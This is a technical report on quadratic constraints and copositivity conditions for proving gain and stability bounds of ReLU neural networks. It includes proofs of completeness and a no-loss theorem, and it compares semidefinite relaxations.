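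The polytopic constraints in that comparison treat each neuron as wᵢ = δᵢvᵢ, with an unknown factor δᵢ between 0 and 1, and require a certain matrix to be positive definite at every corner, where each factor is 0 or 1. Up to sign changes of rows and columns, these corner matrices are the M_D of Theorem 1, so the polytopic test is a version of Theorem 1 with positive definiteness in place of copositivity. The constraint w₁w₂ ≥ 0 fails this stricter test, so the polytopic family excludes it. An extra condition, that the coefficient of each wᵢ² in the constraint be zero or negative, covers the factors strictly between 0 and 1, which ReLU never uses.

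In 2023, a second group, Richardson, Turner and Gunn, derived similar constraints by relaxing the classical ones. Their paper, *Strengthened Circle and Popov Criteria for the stability analysis of feedback systems*, starts from wᵀV(v − w) ≥ 0. For functions whose graphs lie between the lines w = 0 and w = v, the standard version requires V to be diagonal with positive entries. They show that for ReLU, the diagonal entries can have any sign and the off-diagonal entries need only be zero or negative. In the new variables, the constraint is −pᵀVq ≥ 0, which holds because the diagonal terms vanish and the other terms are products of nonnegative numbers with nonnegative coefficients.

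Richardson and colleagues also list the products pᵢpⱼ and qᵢqⱼ, and note that these are nonnegative even if the two factors come from different inputs. Their simplest stability test uses only the pᵢpⱼ terms alongside V, to keep the computation small. Richardson, Turner and colleagues (2024) apply the same constraints to discrete-time systems in *Strengthened stability analysis of discrete-time Lurie systems involving ReLU neural networks*.

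The conference paper by Vahedi Noori and colleagues gathers all of these into one formula. In p and q it is

qᵀQ₂q + pᵀQ₃p + 2pᵀQ̃q ≥ 0,

where the only restriction is that no entry of Q₂ or Q₃ and no off-diagonal entry of Q̃ is negative. Their paper also asks whether one could get more from positive homogeneity, the fact that multiplying a ReLU input by a nonnegative number multiplies the output by the same number. Rescaling the neurons multiplies each coefficient in the formula by a nonnegative number, so the result is already in the family. With the doubly hyperdominant constraints alone, rescaling can help, because it may change the row and column sums.

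The following table puts the families side by side.

| Family | Terms in p and q | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly hyperdominant | pᵢqᵢ and pᵢqⱼ | linked by the row and column sums |
| *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, quadratic part | pᵢqᵢ; pᵢqⱼ + pⱼqᵢ | any for pᵢqᵢ; nonnegative for the sum |
| Richardson and colleagues, all constraints at one input | pᵢqᵢ; pᵢqⱼ, pᵢpⱼ, qᵢqⱼ | any for pᵢqᵢ; nonnegative for the rest |
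| Ebihara and colleagues, copositive part | all products | any that make the form copositive |

Theorem 7 in the complete-set paper by Vahedi Noori and colleagues settles where the first row belongs. It states that adding the doubly hyperdominant constraints to complementarity and the copositive forms gives no new multipliers. In the new variables the proof takes one line:

wᵀQ(v − w) = −pᵀQq = Σ (−Qᵢⱼ)pᵢqⱼ − Σ Qᵢᵢpᵢqᵢ,

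where the first sum runs over i ≠ j. Its coefficients are nonnegative because Q has no positive off-diagonal entries, so it is a copositive form, and the second sum is complementarity. The argument never uses the row and column sums. Vahedi Noori and colleagues had a hint that the result might be true, since their proof of Theorem 2 uses complementarity and copositive forms but no Zames–Falb constraint.

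The extra terms can make a stability proof possible. In *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation*, Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024) proved that a feedback system with five ReLUs is stable using complementarity and nonnegative coefficients, but could not do so with the doubly hyperdominant constraints.

### Complementarity and copositive forms are enough

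Nishinaka and colleagues define the complete set of valid multipliers and the set of sums of complementarity terms and copositive forms. With exact copositivity, these two sets are equal. Nishinaka and colleagues state that the complete set contains the sums, but not whether the two sets are equal. Vahedi Noori and colleagues get a better bound from the complete set in a numerical example and take this as a sign that the sums form a strictly smaller set. The proof of equality below was derived for this report.

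A valid multiplier determines every entry of N that matters for ReLU, and complementarity lets us freely choose the n entries that pair qᵢ with pᵢ. The question is whether we can always choose them so that N is copositive. Matrix theorists call this a copositive completion problem, and Hogben, Johnson and Reams studied the general version in 2005.

Let g be the quadratic form of a valid multiplier, written in q and p. It is nonnegative whenever q ≥ 0, p ≥ 0 and every pᵢqᵢ = 0. Let aᵢ be the coefficient of qᵢ² and bᵢ the coefficient of pᵢ². Setting all the other variables to zero shows that neither is negative. Let h be the form that agrees with g except that the coefficient of each pᵢqᵢ is 2√(aᵢbᵢ), so the corresponding off-diagonal entries of its symmetric matrix are √(aᵢbᵢ). We need to show that h is nonnegative for all q ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0, including points where some pᵢqᵢ > 0.

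Take any such point and look at one neuron i, with the variables of all other neurons fixed. As a function of qᵢ and pᵢ alone,

h = (√aᵢ qᵢ + √bᵢ pᵢ)² + αqᵢ + βpᵢ + γ,

where α, β and γ depend only on the other neurons. The new coefficient was chosen to produce this perfect square.

If aᵢ and bᵢ are both positive, we can move (qᵢ, pᵢ) along the line on which √aᵢ qᵢ + √bᵢ pᵢ is constant. The square does not change, so h is affine along the line, meaning it changes at a constant rate. The part of the line where qᵢ ≥ 0 and pᵢ ≥ 0 is a segment with one end at qᵢ = 0 and the other at pᵢ = 0. An affine function on a segment is smallest at one of the ends, so we can move to that end without increasing h, and pᵢqᵢ = 0 there.

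If aᵢ = 0, the line may never reach pᵢ = 0, so this case needs a separate argument. The number α is a sum of the other neurons' variables, each multiplied by a coefficient from g. To show that none of these coefficients is negative, let x be a variable of another neuron and set everything except qᵢ and x to zero. Complementarity holds at such points, so g is nonnegative there. Since g has no qᵢ² term, a negative coefficient on qᵢx would make g negative for large qᵢ and positive x. Therefore α ≥ 0, and lowering qᵢ to zero does not increase h. If bᵢ = 0, the same argument lets us lower pᵢ to zero.

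We apply this step to each neuron in turn. Each step changes only its own neuron's variables, so complementarity still holds for the neurons already treated. After n steps it holds for all of them, so h equals g, which is nonnegative there. Since no step increased h, it was nonnegative at the starting point too. The matrix of h is therefore copositive, and g differs from h only by multiples of the pᵢqᵢ. Every valid multiplier is thus the sum of a copositive form in (q, p) and complementarity terms. Conversely, every such sum is valid.

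The constraint v₁² + v₂² − 2w₁w₂ ≥ 0, a borderline case from the two-neuron examples, shows the steps in numbers. In the new variables,

g = p₁² + q₁² + p₂² + q₂² − 2p₁q₁ − 2p₂q₂ − 2p₁p₂.

With all four variables equal to 1, g is −2, so its matrix is not copositive. All the squares have coefficient 1, so the recipe replaces each −2pᵢqᵢ with +2pᵢqᵢ and gives

h = (p₁ + q₁)² + (p₂ + q₂)² − 2p₁p₂.

At the same point, h is 6. Moving to p₁ = 2, q₁ = 0, which keeps p₁ + q₁ = 2, lowers h to 4. Doing the same for the second neuron lowers it to 0. This point has v = w = (2, 2), which is a ReLU pair, and the original constraint holds there with equality.

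The gain claim for w₁ − w₂ is an example of the other case. The squares q₁² and q₂² have coefficient 1, but there are no p₁² or p₂² terms, so we follow the recipe and set the coefficients of p₁q₁ and p₂q₂ to zero. This leaves q₁² + q₂² + 2p₁p₂, and restoring the complementarity terms gives the same algebraic certificate as before.

A solver can treat the copositive matrix and the complementarity weights as separate unknowns, because the proof guarantees that they can represent any valid multiplier. It therefore doesn't have to compute these square roots, which would break the linear dependence that a semidefinite program needs. The same guarantee also covers constraint families with no obvious connection to products of p and q. For example, every polytopic constraint is a sum of complementarity terms and a copositive form.

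With this result, one copositivity test on a 60 × 60 matrix replaces the billion or more tests on 30 × 30 matrices that Theorem 1 requires for 30 neurons. The larger test contains all the smaller ones, so the worst-case difficulty remains. Ebihara and colleagues note that deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, which means no known method is fast for all large matrices. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* calls the complete characterization computationally prohibitive when applied to all hidden neurons at once, and uses it on blocks of neurons instead. Within each block, one copositive matrix with two rows per neuron can also replace the separate conditions for the sign patterns.

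The equality also means that missing constraints cannot explain the better bound in the 2024 example, so the difference must come from the approximate copositivity tests used in the computation. Vahedi Noori and colleagues did not return to this question in a later paper on constraints that link ReLU values across time steps. They used the family with nonnegative coefficients and left the more general copositive constraints to future work.

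## What a complete set guarantees about a certificate

For a ReLU network without biases, every true property stated as a strict quadratic inequality has a proof that uses a single multiplier from the complete set. A solver that could search the whole set exactly would therefore never fail for lack of a constraint. Smaller families give no such guarantee, and a missing constraint can make a large difference even in a network with two neurons.

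### A network that returns its own input

The network f(x) = Φ(x) − Φ(−x) always returns x, so its gain is 1. For example, it computes 3 − 0 for x = 3 and 0 − 3 for x = −3. The neuron inputs are v = (x, −x), and the output is w₁ − w₂.

Suppose the solver has the complementarity constraints and the doubly hyperdominant slope constraints. All of these contain v − w as a factor, so they hold with equality if w = v. The solver therefore can't exclude w = (x, −x), which gives an output of 2x, and it can't prove a gain bound below 2. It can prove 2 itself, since

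4x² − (w₁ − w₂)² = (w₁ + w₂)² + 2(x² − w₁²) + 2(x² − w₂²)

and no ReLU output is larger in size than its input. Adding every other valid constraint on a single neuron changes nothing, because the identity function satisfies those as well.

One constraint between the two neurons closes the gap. With q₁ = w₁ − x and q₂ = w₂ + x,

x² − (w₁ − w₂)² = (w₂ − q₁)² + 4w₁w₂ − 2w₁q₁ − 2w₂q₂.

The last two terms are zero by complementarity, and w₁w₂ ≥ 0 because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the gain is at most 1. In this network w₁w₂ is always zero, since x and −x can't both be positive, but the constraint w₁w₂ ≥ 0 still helps because it excludes the false outputs w = (x, −x), for which w₁w₂ = −x².

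### The no-loss theorem

Let the vector y collect the network's input and the outputs of all its neurons, so y = (x, w₁, w₂) in the example. The neuron inputs and outputs depend linearly on y, so (v, w) = Ly for some matrix L built from the weights. For a deep network, v lists the inputs to the neurons in every layer, and w lists their outputs. Vahedi Noori and colleagues stack layers this way so that one repeated ReLU represents all the neurons.

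The property to prove is that yᵀQy < 0 for every nonzero y with w = Φ(v). For a gain bound γ, the expression yᵀQy is the squared length of the output minus γ² times the squared length of the input.

The theorem states that the property is true if and only if some M in the complete set makes Q + LᵀML negative definite, meaning that its quadratic form is negative for every nonzero vector.

The ordinary S-procedure proves one direction. If M makes the sum negative definite and a nonzero y satisfies the ReLU relation, then yᵀQy < −(v, w)ᵀM(v, w) ≤ 0, where the second inequality holds because M is valid.

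The other direction would be easy if y were just (v, w), with no weights connecting the signals. The property would then itself be a quadratic constraint on ReLU, and M = −Q − εI would be valid for a small enough ε > 0. Weights make the problem harder because the gain claim for f has to hold only for neuron inputs of the form (x, −x), while M has to be valid for every pair (v₁, v₂). It isn't obvious that a claim about some inputs always follows from a constraint that holds for all of them.

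For gains, the theorem implies that the best provable bound equals the true gain. In a feedforward network without biases, all signals are zero when the input is zero, so the strict inequality holds for every γ above the true gain, and a suitable M exists for each such γ. In the example, the certificate for γ = 1 is not quite strict, because the square (w₂ − q₁)² vanishes when x = 0 and w₁ = w₂. For any γ > 1, raising both complementarity weights from 2 to 2 + 2δ makes the certificate strict if 0 < 2δ < γ² − 1.

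### Proof

We derived the following proof for ReLU using a familiar approach from control theory. Suppose no M in the complete set makes Q + LᵀML negative definite. We want to find a signal vector that obeys the ReLU and violates the property.

The matrices Q + LᵀML form a convex set, and by assumption none of them is negative definite. The negative definite matrices form an open convex set, so a hyperplane separates the two. For symmetric matrices, this means that there is a nonzero symmetric matrix Z with

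tr(ZN) ≤ 0 for every negative definite N, and tr(Z(Q + LᵀML)) ≥ 0 for every valid M,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The threshold can be zero because every positive multiple of a negative definite matrix is also negative definite.

Letting N approach −uuᵀ for an arbitrary vector u gives uᵀZu ≥ 0, so Z is positive semidefinite. Choosing M = 0 gives tr(QZ) ≥ 0. Any positive multiple of a valid M is also valid, so if tr(ZLᵀML) were negative, a large enough multiple would violate the second inequality. Therefore tr(M·LZLᵀ) = tr(ZLᵀML) ≥ 0 for every valid M.

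The next step uses completeness. The sums of matrices ggᵀ, where each g = (v, w) is an input-output pair of the ReLU, form a closed convex cone. The cone is closed because the ReLU pairs of length 1 form a closed and bounded set, and ggᵀ has trace 1 for each of them.

If LZLᵀ were outside this cone, a second hyperplane would separate it from the cone. There would be a symmetric matrix M with gᵀMg ≥ 0 for every ReLU pair g, but with tr(M·LZLᵀ) < 0. The first condition says that M is valid, so the complete set contains it, and the second contradicts what we have just shown. Hence

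LZLᵀ = g₁g₁ᵀ + … + g_K g_Kᵀ

for some ReLU pairs g₁, …, g_K. With an incomplete family, this step could fail, because the family might not contain the separating M.

It remains to split Z itself in the same way. Since Z is positive semidefinite, we can write Z = YYᵀ. Let G be the matrix with columns g₁, …, g_K. Then (LY)(LY)ᵀ = GGᵀ. If we add zero columns to give Y and G the same width, this equation implies that G = LYU for some orthogonal matrix U, which represents a rotation or reflection. Let y₁, y₂, … be the columns of YU. They satisfy

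Z = y₁y₁ᵀ + y₂y₂ᵀ + … and Lyₖ = gₖ,

so every yₖ obeys the ReLU. Any added zero column in G causes no trouble, since Φ(0) = 0.

The numbers yₖᵀQyₖ sum to tr(QZ), which is at least zero. Z is not zero, so at least one yₖ is nonzero. If yₖᵀQyₖ were negative for every nonzero yₖ, the sum would be negative. Some nonzero yₖ therefore has yₖᵀQyₖ ≥ 0, and the property is false.

The rotation U matters because an arbitrary factorization of Z may contain no ReLU pairs. For one neuron with y = (v, w), the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, 0) give the matrix Z with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The vectors (0, 1)/√2 and (2, 1)/√2 give the same Z, but neither is a ReLU pair. Someone who factored Z the second way might wrongly conclude that Z described no real behavior of the neuron.

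### Reading a counterexample from a failed search

The proof shows that if a search over the whole complete set finds no certificate, the failed search contains a counterexample. The simplest case is a matrix Z of rank one, where Z = yyᵀ determines y up to sign.

Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, use this idea with a smaller family. They bound how far a network's output can move when the input stays within a given distance of a target. They also solve the dual problem, in which the unknown is a matrix like Z. If the best dual matrix has rank one, the computed bound is exact, and the matrix contains the worst-case input. This test can therefore show that a bound is exact even when the family is incomplete, but an exact bound isn't guaranteed in advance.

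*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) starts from the dual side. It describes each neuron by the nonnegative numbers p = w and q = w − v and collects products of signals in one matrix. This matrix must be completely positive, which means that it is a sum of terms uuᵀ with every entry of each vector u nonnegative, and its entry for each product pᵢqᵢ must be zero.

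These two requirements force every u to obey the ReLU. The entry for pᵢqᵢ is a sum of one nonnegative product from each vector u, so if the sum is zero, every product is zero. Without the sign condition, products can cancel. For example, (p, q) = (1, 1) and (1, −1) contribute 1 and −1, so the total is zero although complementarity fails for both. Brown and colleagues identify this kind of cancellation as a source of loose bounds in semidefinite relaxations.

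### Lossless S-procedures

Control theorists call an S-procedure lossless if a certificate exists whenever the property is true. This is rare with a short list of constraints. Besides the single constraint covered by the S-lemma, *Conic S-Procedure And Constrained Dissipativity* lists two constraints on complex vectors as a lossless case.

*Generalized S-procedure and finite frequency KYP lemma* (Iwasaki, Meinsma and Fu, 2000) moved from short lists of multipliers to whole sets. *Optimal Guaranteed Cost Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems subject to Structured Uncertainties* (Massera, Terra and Wolf, 2018) restates its definition of a lossless set. Such a set is convex and contains all positive multiples of its members. Any nonzero positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies every constraint in the trace form must also split into rank-one terms whose vectors each satisfy every constraint.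 The proof above establishes this splitting for ReLU, whatever the weights in L.

*Symmetric Formulation of the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov Lemma and Exact Losslessness Condition* (Tanaka and Langbort, 2011) calls the same splitting rank-one separability. It reports that this property is necessary and sufficient for a lossless S-procedure when Q can be any matrix, and attributes the result to *Generalized KYP lemma* (Iwasaki and Hara, 2005).

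The general theory concerns vectors that satisfy all the constraints. For ReLU, these include the pairs of the flipped ReLU, which do not affect whether a quadratic claim holds.

In *Generalizing the KYP Lemma to Multiple Frequency Intervals*, Pipeleers, Iwasaki and Hara (2014) use the same kind of argument for inequalities over ranges of frequencies. They turn a failed matrix inequality into a positive semidefinite matrix, factor it, and show that one of the resulting vectors violates the original claim. Their theorem needs an assumption to guarantee the violation. When the assumption doesn't hold, they suggest building the vectors anyway and checking how close each comes to violating the claim, which indicates how conservative the test is.

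### What a smaller family loses

A family can be smaller than the complete set and still prove just as much. If M + S gives a certificate and S is positive semidefinite, then M alone gives one too, because removing S cannot increase the quadratic form. Including limits of the family's members doesn't let it prove more either, because a strict inequality still holds after a small enough change in M. A fair comparison therefore starts by adding positive semidefinite matrices to the family's members and including all limits.

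If the enlarged family still lacks some valid multiplier M₀, the original family cannot certify some true property. One example is the property for a single layer with y = (v, w) and Q = −M₀ − εI, where ε > 0. This property is true because (v, w)ᵀM₀(v, w) is never negative for ReLU and the ε term makes the inequality strict.

A proof needs a multiplier M from the family for which M₀ + εI − M is positive definite. Then M₀ + εI is the sum of M and a positive semidefinite matrix, so it belongs to the enlarged family. If such an M existed for every ε > 0, M₀ would be a limit of members of the enlarged family and would also belong to it. But M₀ is not in the enlarged family, so for some ε > 0 no proof exists.

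Together with the theorem, this shows that a family of valid multipliers can prove every true property of this kind, for all networks, if and only if its enlargement is the complete set. Complementarity terms and copositive forms in p and q meet this condition because their sums are the complete set. The doubly hyperdominant family does not meet it, even with complementarity terms added. For example, it can't prove every true property of this kind for the network that returns its own input.

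Using the complete set for each layer separately also fails. One example is the network Φ(x) − Φ(Φ(x)), with w₁ = Φ(x) in the first layer and w₂ = Φ(w₁) in the second. The second ReLU doesn't change w₁, which is already nonnegative, so the output w₁ − w₂ is always zero.

A solver that treats the layers separately can't exclude w₁ = x and w₂ = 0. The identity satisfies every constraint on the first neuron, and the zero function satisfies every constraint on the second. The output would then be x, so no gain bound below 1 is provable. With q₂ = w₂ − w₁, a constraint between the layers settles the matter:

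−(w₁ − w₂)² = w₁q₂ − w₂q₂.

The first term on the right is nonnegative and the second is zero, so w₁ − w₂ must be zero. The guarantee therefore requires the complete set for all neurons at once. The block-by-block approach in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* reduces the computation but loses this guarantee because it can miss relations between blocks.

To meet the criterion, a family must work for every network and every quadratic property, but a particular network may need far fewer constraints. For the network that returns its own input, complementarity and the single product w₁w₂ are enough. Tanaka and Langbort point out more generally that the condition for losslessness becomes weaker if Q belongs to a restricted class. An incomplete family can therefore give an exact answer for a particular network, and the theorem is no reason to include constraints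 that the network doesn't need.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The property must be a strict quadratic inequality, because a certificate may not exist if equality is allowed. Suppose y = (x, t), and a neuron with input x has its output connected so that w = −x. The equation Φ(x) = −x has only the solution x = 0, so xt ≤ 0 holds for every permitted y. Yet LᵀML can add only a multiple of x², and mx² + xt is positive at x = 1 for large enough t, whatever the value of m. This example relies on a feedback connection. For the gain of a feedforward network, requiring strict inequality makes no practical difference, since one can still prove every bound above the true gain.

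A feedback loop can be proved stable with a quadratic storage function, an energy-like function that must decrease. For a given storage function, the required decrease is a quadratic inequality, yᵀQy < 0, but stability itself is not. In their conclusion, Vahedi Noori and colleagues leave open whether the complete set is conservative in such an analysis. The theorem shows that the constraints add no conservatism once the storage function and the gain bound are fixed. However, a stable loop may have no quadratic storage function, and no additional constraint on the ReLU can change that.

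The network must have no biases, because biases would require an extra coordinate fixed at 1. The formulation by Brown and colleagues includes this coordinate and is exact for networks with biases and bounded inputs.

The property must also hold for all inputs. For example, the network Φ(−x) has gain 1, but its output is zero whenever x ≥ 0. A multiplier that is valid for every input can't prove a gain below 1 for x ≥ 0, because the certificate doesn't include this restriction. Restricting the inputs to a ball around zero makes no difference, because multiplying the input of a bias-free network by a positive number multiplies every signal by the same number. A quadratic inequality that holds near zero therefore holds everywhere.

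The last condition is that the solver must handle copositivity exactly, and the theorem does not make that easier. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) explain that the difficulty of exact network verification lies in the search over cases when it is written as an integer program, and entirely in the requirement that a matrix be completely positive when it is written as a completely positive program. They relax this requirement, asking only that the matrix be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. In their tests on 100 ReLU networks, the resulting bounds matched the exact answer in 95% of cases.

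## Replacing copositivity by conditions a solver can handle

Both exact descriptions of the complete set require matrices to be copositive. Semidefinite programs cannot generally impose this condition, so engineers replace it with a stricter one that excludes some valid multipliers.

### Why membership is hard to test

The outputs of n ReLU neurons can form any vector w without negative entries. For a symmetric n × n matrix C, the constraint wᵀCw ≥ 0 is therefore valid exactly when C is copositive, so any method that decides membership in the complete set also decides copositivity. Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 that deciding copositivity is co-NP-complete. If C is not copositive, there is always a short proof, namely a nonnegative vector w for which wᵀCw < 0.

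Constraints built from graphs show where the difficulty comes from. Take a graph with one vertex for each neuron, and let α be the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The constraint

t(Σ wᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼ) − (Σ wᵢ)² ≥ 0,

where the sum of products runs over the edges, is valid exactly when t ≥ α. Smaller values fail because setting w to 1 on a largest such set and to 0 elsewhere makes the left side tα − α². Vargas and Laurent (2023), in *Copositive matrices, sums of squares and the stability number of a graph*, derive the other direction from a theorem of Motzkin and Straus. Computing α is a famous NP-hard problem, and anyone who could quickly tell which values of t give a valid constraint could solve it.

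*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verifying networks is also coNP-hard, even with one hidden layer and one output. With the complete set, this difficulty lies only in the requirement that the multiplier belong to the set.

### The standard relaxation

The usual substitute for copositivity is to require that a matrix equal S + N, where S is positive semidefinite and N has no negative entries. Any such sum is copositive, and a solver can treat the entries of N as extra unknowns. Brown and colleagues obtain the dual of this relaxation by weakening complete positivity.

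The relaxation is exact for 2 × 2 matrices, because a copositive matrix with a negative off-diagonal entry is positive semidefinite, and any other copositive matrix of that size has no negative entries. Diananda proved in 1962 that the relaxation is exact for all matrices up to size 4. So with at most four neurons, the relaxed conditions of Theorem 1 still give the whole complete set. By the no-loss theorem, a semidefinite program can then find the true gain of any bias-free feedforward network of that size, up to numerical accuracy.

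### The Horn matrix

The relaxation first fails at size 5. For five neurons arranged in a cycle, with an edge between neighbors, α = 2, so the graph constraint with t = 2 is valid. Its matrix is the Horn matrix H, which has 1 on the diagonal and for neighbors, and −1 for non-neighbors. With the neurons numbered around the cycle, its first row is (1, 1, −1, −1, 1).

An identity due to Parrilo proves that H is copositive. With indices that wrap around after 5, it reads

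(z₁ + … + z₅) · zᵀHz = Σ zᵢ(zᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ + zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊₂ − zᵢ₊₃)² + 4 Σ zᵢ₋₁zᵢzᵢ₊₁.

For z ≥ 0, the right side is nonnegative, and so is the sum that multiplies zᵀHz.

Now suppose that H = S + N. At z = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), the form zᵀHz is zero. Since zᵀSz and zᵀNz are both nonnegative, zᵀSz = 0, and because S is positive semidefinite, Sz = 0. Columns 1 and 3 of S therefore sum to zero, and the same argument works for every pair of non-neighbors. Each of the five steps from column 1 to 3, 5, 2, 4 and back to 1 flips the column's sign, so column 1 equals its own negative. All the columns of S are then zero, so H = N, which is impossible because H has negative entries and N does not. This is a variant of Vargas and Laurent's proof.

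For this graph, the relaxation accepts the constraint only when t ≥ √5 ≈ 2.236, although the constraint is valid for every t ≥ 2.

### Tighter hierarchies

Parrilo's identity suggests a way to accept more matrices, which is to multiply the form by a positive factor before looking for squares. Substitute zᵢ = xᵢ², so that the condition z ≥ 0 holds automatically. A matrix M belongs to level r of the hierarchy if

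(Σ xᵢ²)ʳ · Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢ²xⱼ²

is a sum of squares of polynomials. Level 0 is the standard relaxation, and each level contains the one before. The Horn matrix is in level 1. According to Baek and Vargas (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Copositive Matrices via Recursive Identities*, Parrilo proposed the certificate for r = 1, and de Klerk and Pasechnik later defined the levels for all r.

De Klerk and Pasechnik also introduced a less computationally demanding hierarchy that needs only linear programming. Level r multiplies zᵀMz by (Σ zᵢ)ʳ and accepts M if the product has no negative coefficients. For example, level 1 accepts z₁² − z₁z₂ + z₂² because (z₁ + z₂)(z₁² − z₁z₂ + z₂²) = z₁³ + z₂³. No level accepts (z₁ − z₂)², because its product with (z₁ + z₂)ʳ is zero at (1, 1), where any nonzero polynomial without negative coefficients is positive.

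The semidefinite hierarchy grows quickly because level r needs a matrix with one row for each monomial of degree r + 2. Shen and Zhong (2026) explain in *Explicit Separators for Consecutive Levels of Parrilo's Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy* that a solver can split this matrix into blocks because the polynomial contains only even powers. The table gives the resulting sizes.

| Size of M | Monomials, level 1 | Largest block, level 1 | Monomials, level 2 | Largest block, level 2 |
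|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 5 | 70 | 15 |
| 10 | 220 | 10 | 715 | 55 |
| 20 | 1,540 | 20 | 8,855 | 210 |
| 40 | 11,480 | 40 | 123,410 | 820 |

Level 1 is practical for matrices of moderate size. For a 40 × 40 matrix, it uses 40 blocks of size 40 and 9,880 scalars. At level 2, one block already has 820 rows.

A theorem of Pólya implies that every strictly copositive matrix, one whose form is positive for all nonzero z ≥ 0, belongs to some level. The theorem does not cover copositive matrices whose form is zero at some nonzero z ≥ 0. At size 5, every copositive matrix still belongs to some level, but no single level contains them all. Shen and Zhong construct matrices that first appear at levels 2, 3 and 4. From size 6 on, some copositive matrices are in no level, such as the Horn matrix with an extra row and column of zeros. A different reformulation can't fully solve the problem either,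 because Bodirsky, Kummer and Thom proved that no semidefinite program of any size describes the copositive 5 × 5 matrices exactly.

The hierarchy can still prove strict inequalities despite these exceptions. The following argument is this report's own. If a multiplier M from the complete set proves a strict property, then M + εI also proves it for small enough ε > 0, and every sign-pattern matrix of M + εI is strictly copositive. There are finitely many patterns, so some level of the hierarchy accepts them all. The hierarchy therefore eventually proves every true property that the no-loss theorem covers, but the required level can be high, and there is no general way to know it in advance.

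For the graph constraints, level α − 1 is enough to accept the constraint with t = α. De Klerk and Pasechnik conjectured this in 2002, and Baek and Vargas proved it using identities that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced.

Multiplying each zᵢ by its own positive number doesn't change whether a matrix is copositive, but it may change which level contains the matrix. Dickinson, Dür and colleagues proved that level 1 contains every copositive 5 × 5 matrix whose diagonal entries are all 1. We can therefore test a given 5 × 5 matrix with a positive diagonal exactly by rescaling its diagonal entries to 1 and checking whether level 1 contains the result. If a diagonal entry is zero, the rest of its row must be nonnegative for the matrix to be copositive, and deleting that row and column leaves a 4 × 4 matrix, for which level 0 is exact. This method doesn't work when searching for an unknown multiplier,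 because the scaling depends on diagonal entries that the solver has yet to find.

### Many small conditions or one large condition

Theorem 1 gives the sign-pattern form of the complete set, with 2ⁿ conditions on n × n matrices. The single-matrix form has one condition on a 2n × 2n matrix in p and q, with a free entry for each product pᵢqᵢ. The table compares the two forms after the standard relaxation, counting only the off-diagonal entries of N because S can absorb the diagonal ones.

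| Neurons | Sign-pattern form | Entries of N, all patterns | Single-matrix form | Entries of N | Free entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 matrices of size 4 | 96 | 1 matrix of size 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 matrices of size 10 | 46,080 | 1 matrix of size 20 | 180 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 matrices of size 20 | 199,229,440 | 1 matrix of size 40 | 760 | 20 |

For four neurons, the two forms take similar amounts of time. Vahedi Noori and colleagues report 22.1 seconds for the sign-pattern form and 17.5 seconds for the single-matrix form on their feedback example. With 20 neurons, the sign-pattern form is intractable.

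The two forms describe the same set when copositivity is exact, but the sets can differ under the relaxation. If the large matrix is a sum S + N, so is each n × n submatrix, so the sign-pattern form accepts every multiplier that the single-matrix form accepts. The single-matrix form can reject multipliers that the sign-pattern form accepts. With three or four neurons, the sign-pattern matrices have size 3 or 4, where Diananda's theorem applies, but the single matrix has size 6 or 8, which the theorem does not cover.

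The following three-neuron example, worked out here, shows that the gap is real. It places the Horn matrix on the variables p₁, q₁, p₂, q₂ and p₃, in that order around the cycle, and leaves out the products p₁q₁ and p₂q₂, which are zero for ReLU:

p₁² + q₁² + p₂² + q₂² + p₃² + 2(q₁p₂ + q₂p₃ + p₁p₃) − 2(p₁p₂ + p₁q₂ + q₁q₂ + q₁p₃ + p₂p₃) ≥ 0.

| Neurons 1 and 2 | Left side |
|---|---|
| on, on | (p₁ − p₂ + p₃)² |
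| on, off | (p₁ − q₂ + p₃)² + 4q₂p₃ |
| off, on | (q₁ + p₂ − p₃)² |
| off, off | (q₂ + p₃ − q₁)² |

The rows cover both states of neuron 3, because p₃ is zero when the neuron is off. One row is a square plus a nonnegative product and the others are squares, so the constraint is valid and meets the relaxed sign-pattern condition.

The relaxed single-matrix form excludes this constraint, whatever values the free entries take. The proof that the Horn matrix is not a sum S + N used only pairs of non-neighbors. The free entries p₁q₁ and p₂q₂ belong to neighbors, so changing them does not affect that proof. The same constraint works for four neurons if the fourth doesn't appear in it. Such gaps can explain why Vahedi Noori and colleagues obtained a better bound from the sign-pattern form in their four-neuron example.

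With one or two neurons, the single matrix has size at most 4, so both relaxations are exact. With five or more neurons, neither is exact, because both exclude the Horn constraint wᵀHw ≥ 0.

### Testing a candidate multiplier

A sensible first step in deciding whether a given M is valid is to look for an input v that violates the constraint. Random sampling or local minimization takes little computation and is often enough. For a systematic search, *An Analytic Center Cutting Plane Method to Determine Complete Positivity* (2020) uses a mixed-integer linear program due to Xia, Vera and Zuluaga. The program finds the minimum of yᵀXy over vectors y ≥ 0 whose entries add up to 1. If the minimum is negative, the minimizing y is a violating vector; otherwise, X is copositive. Rounding inside the solver can produce a false solution, so the result needs checking.

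One such program can replace the 2ⁿ separate tests. In the single-matrix form, each free entry is set to √(aᵢbᵢ), as in the earlier equality proof, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the coefficients of qᵢ² and pᵢ². M is then valid exactly when the resulting matrix is copositive. If the program finds a vector that gives a negative value, the steps of that proof turn it into a counterexample v = p − q for ReLU. A negative aᵢ or bᵢ gives a counterexample directly, as does a negative coefficient in the row of a zero aᵢ or bᵢ, and both cases should be ruled out first.

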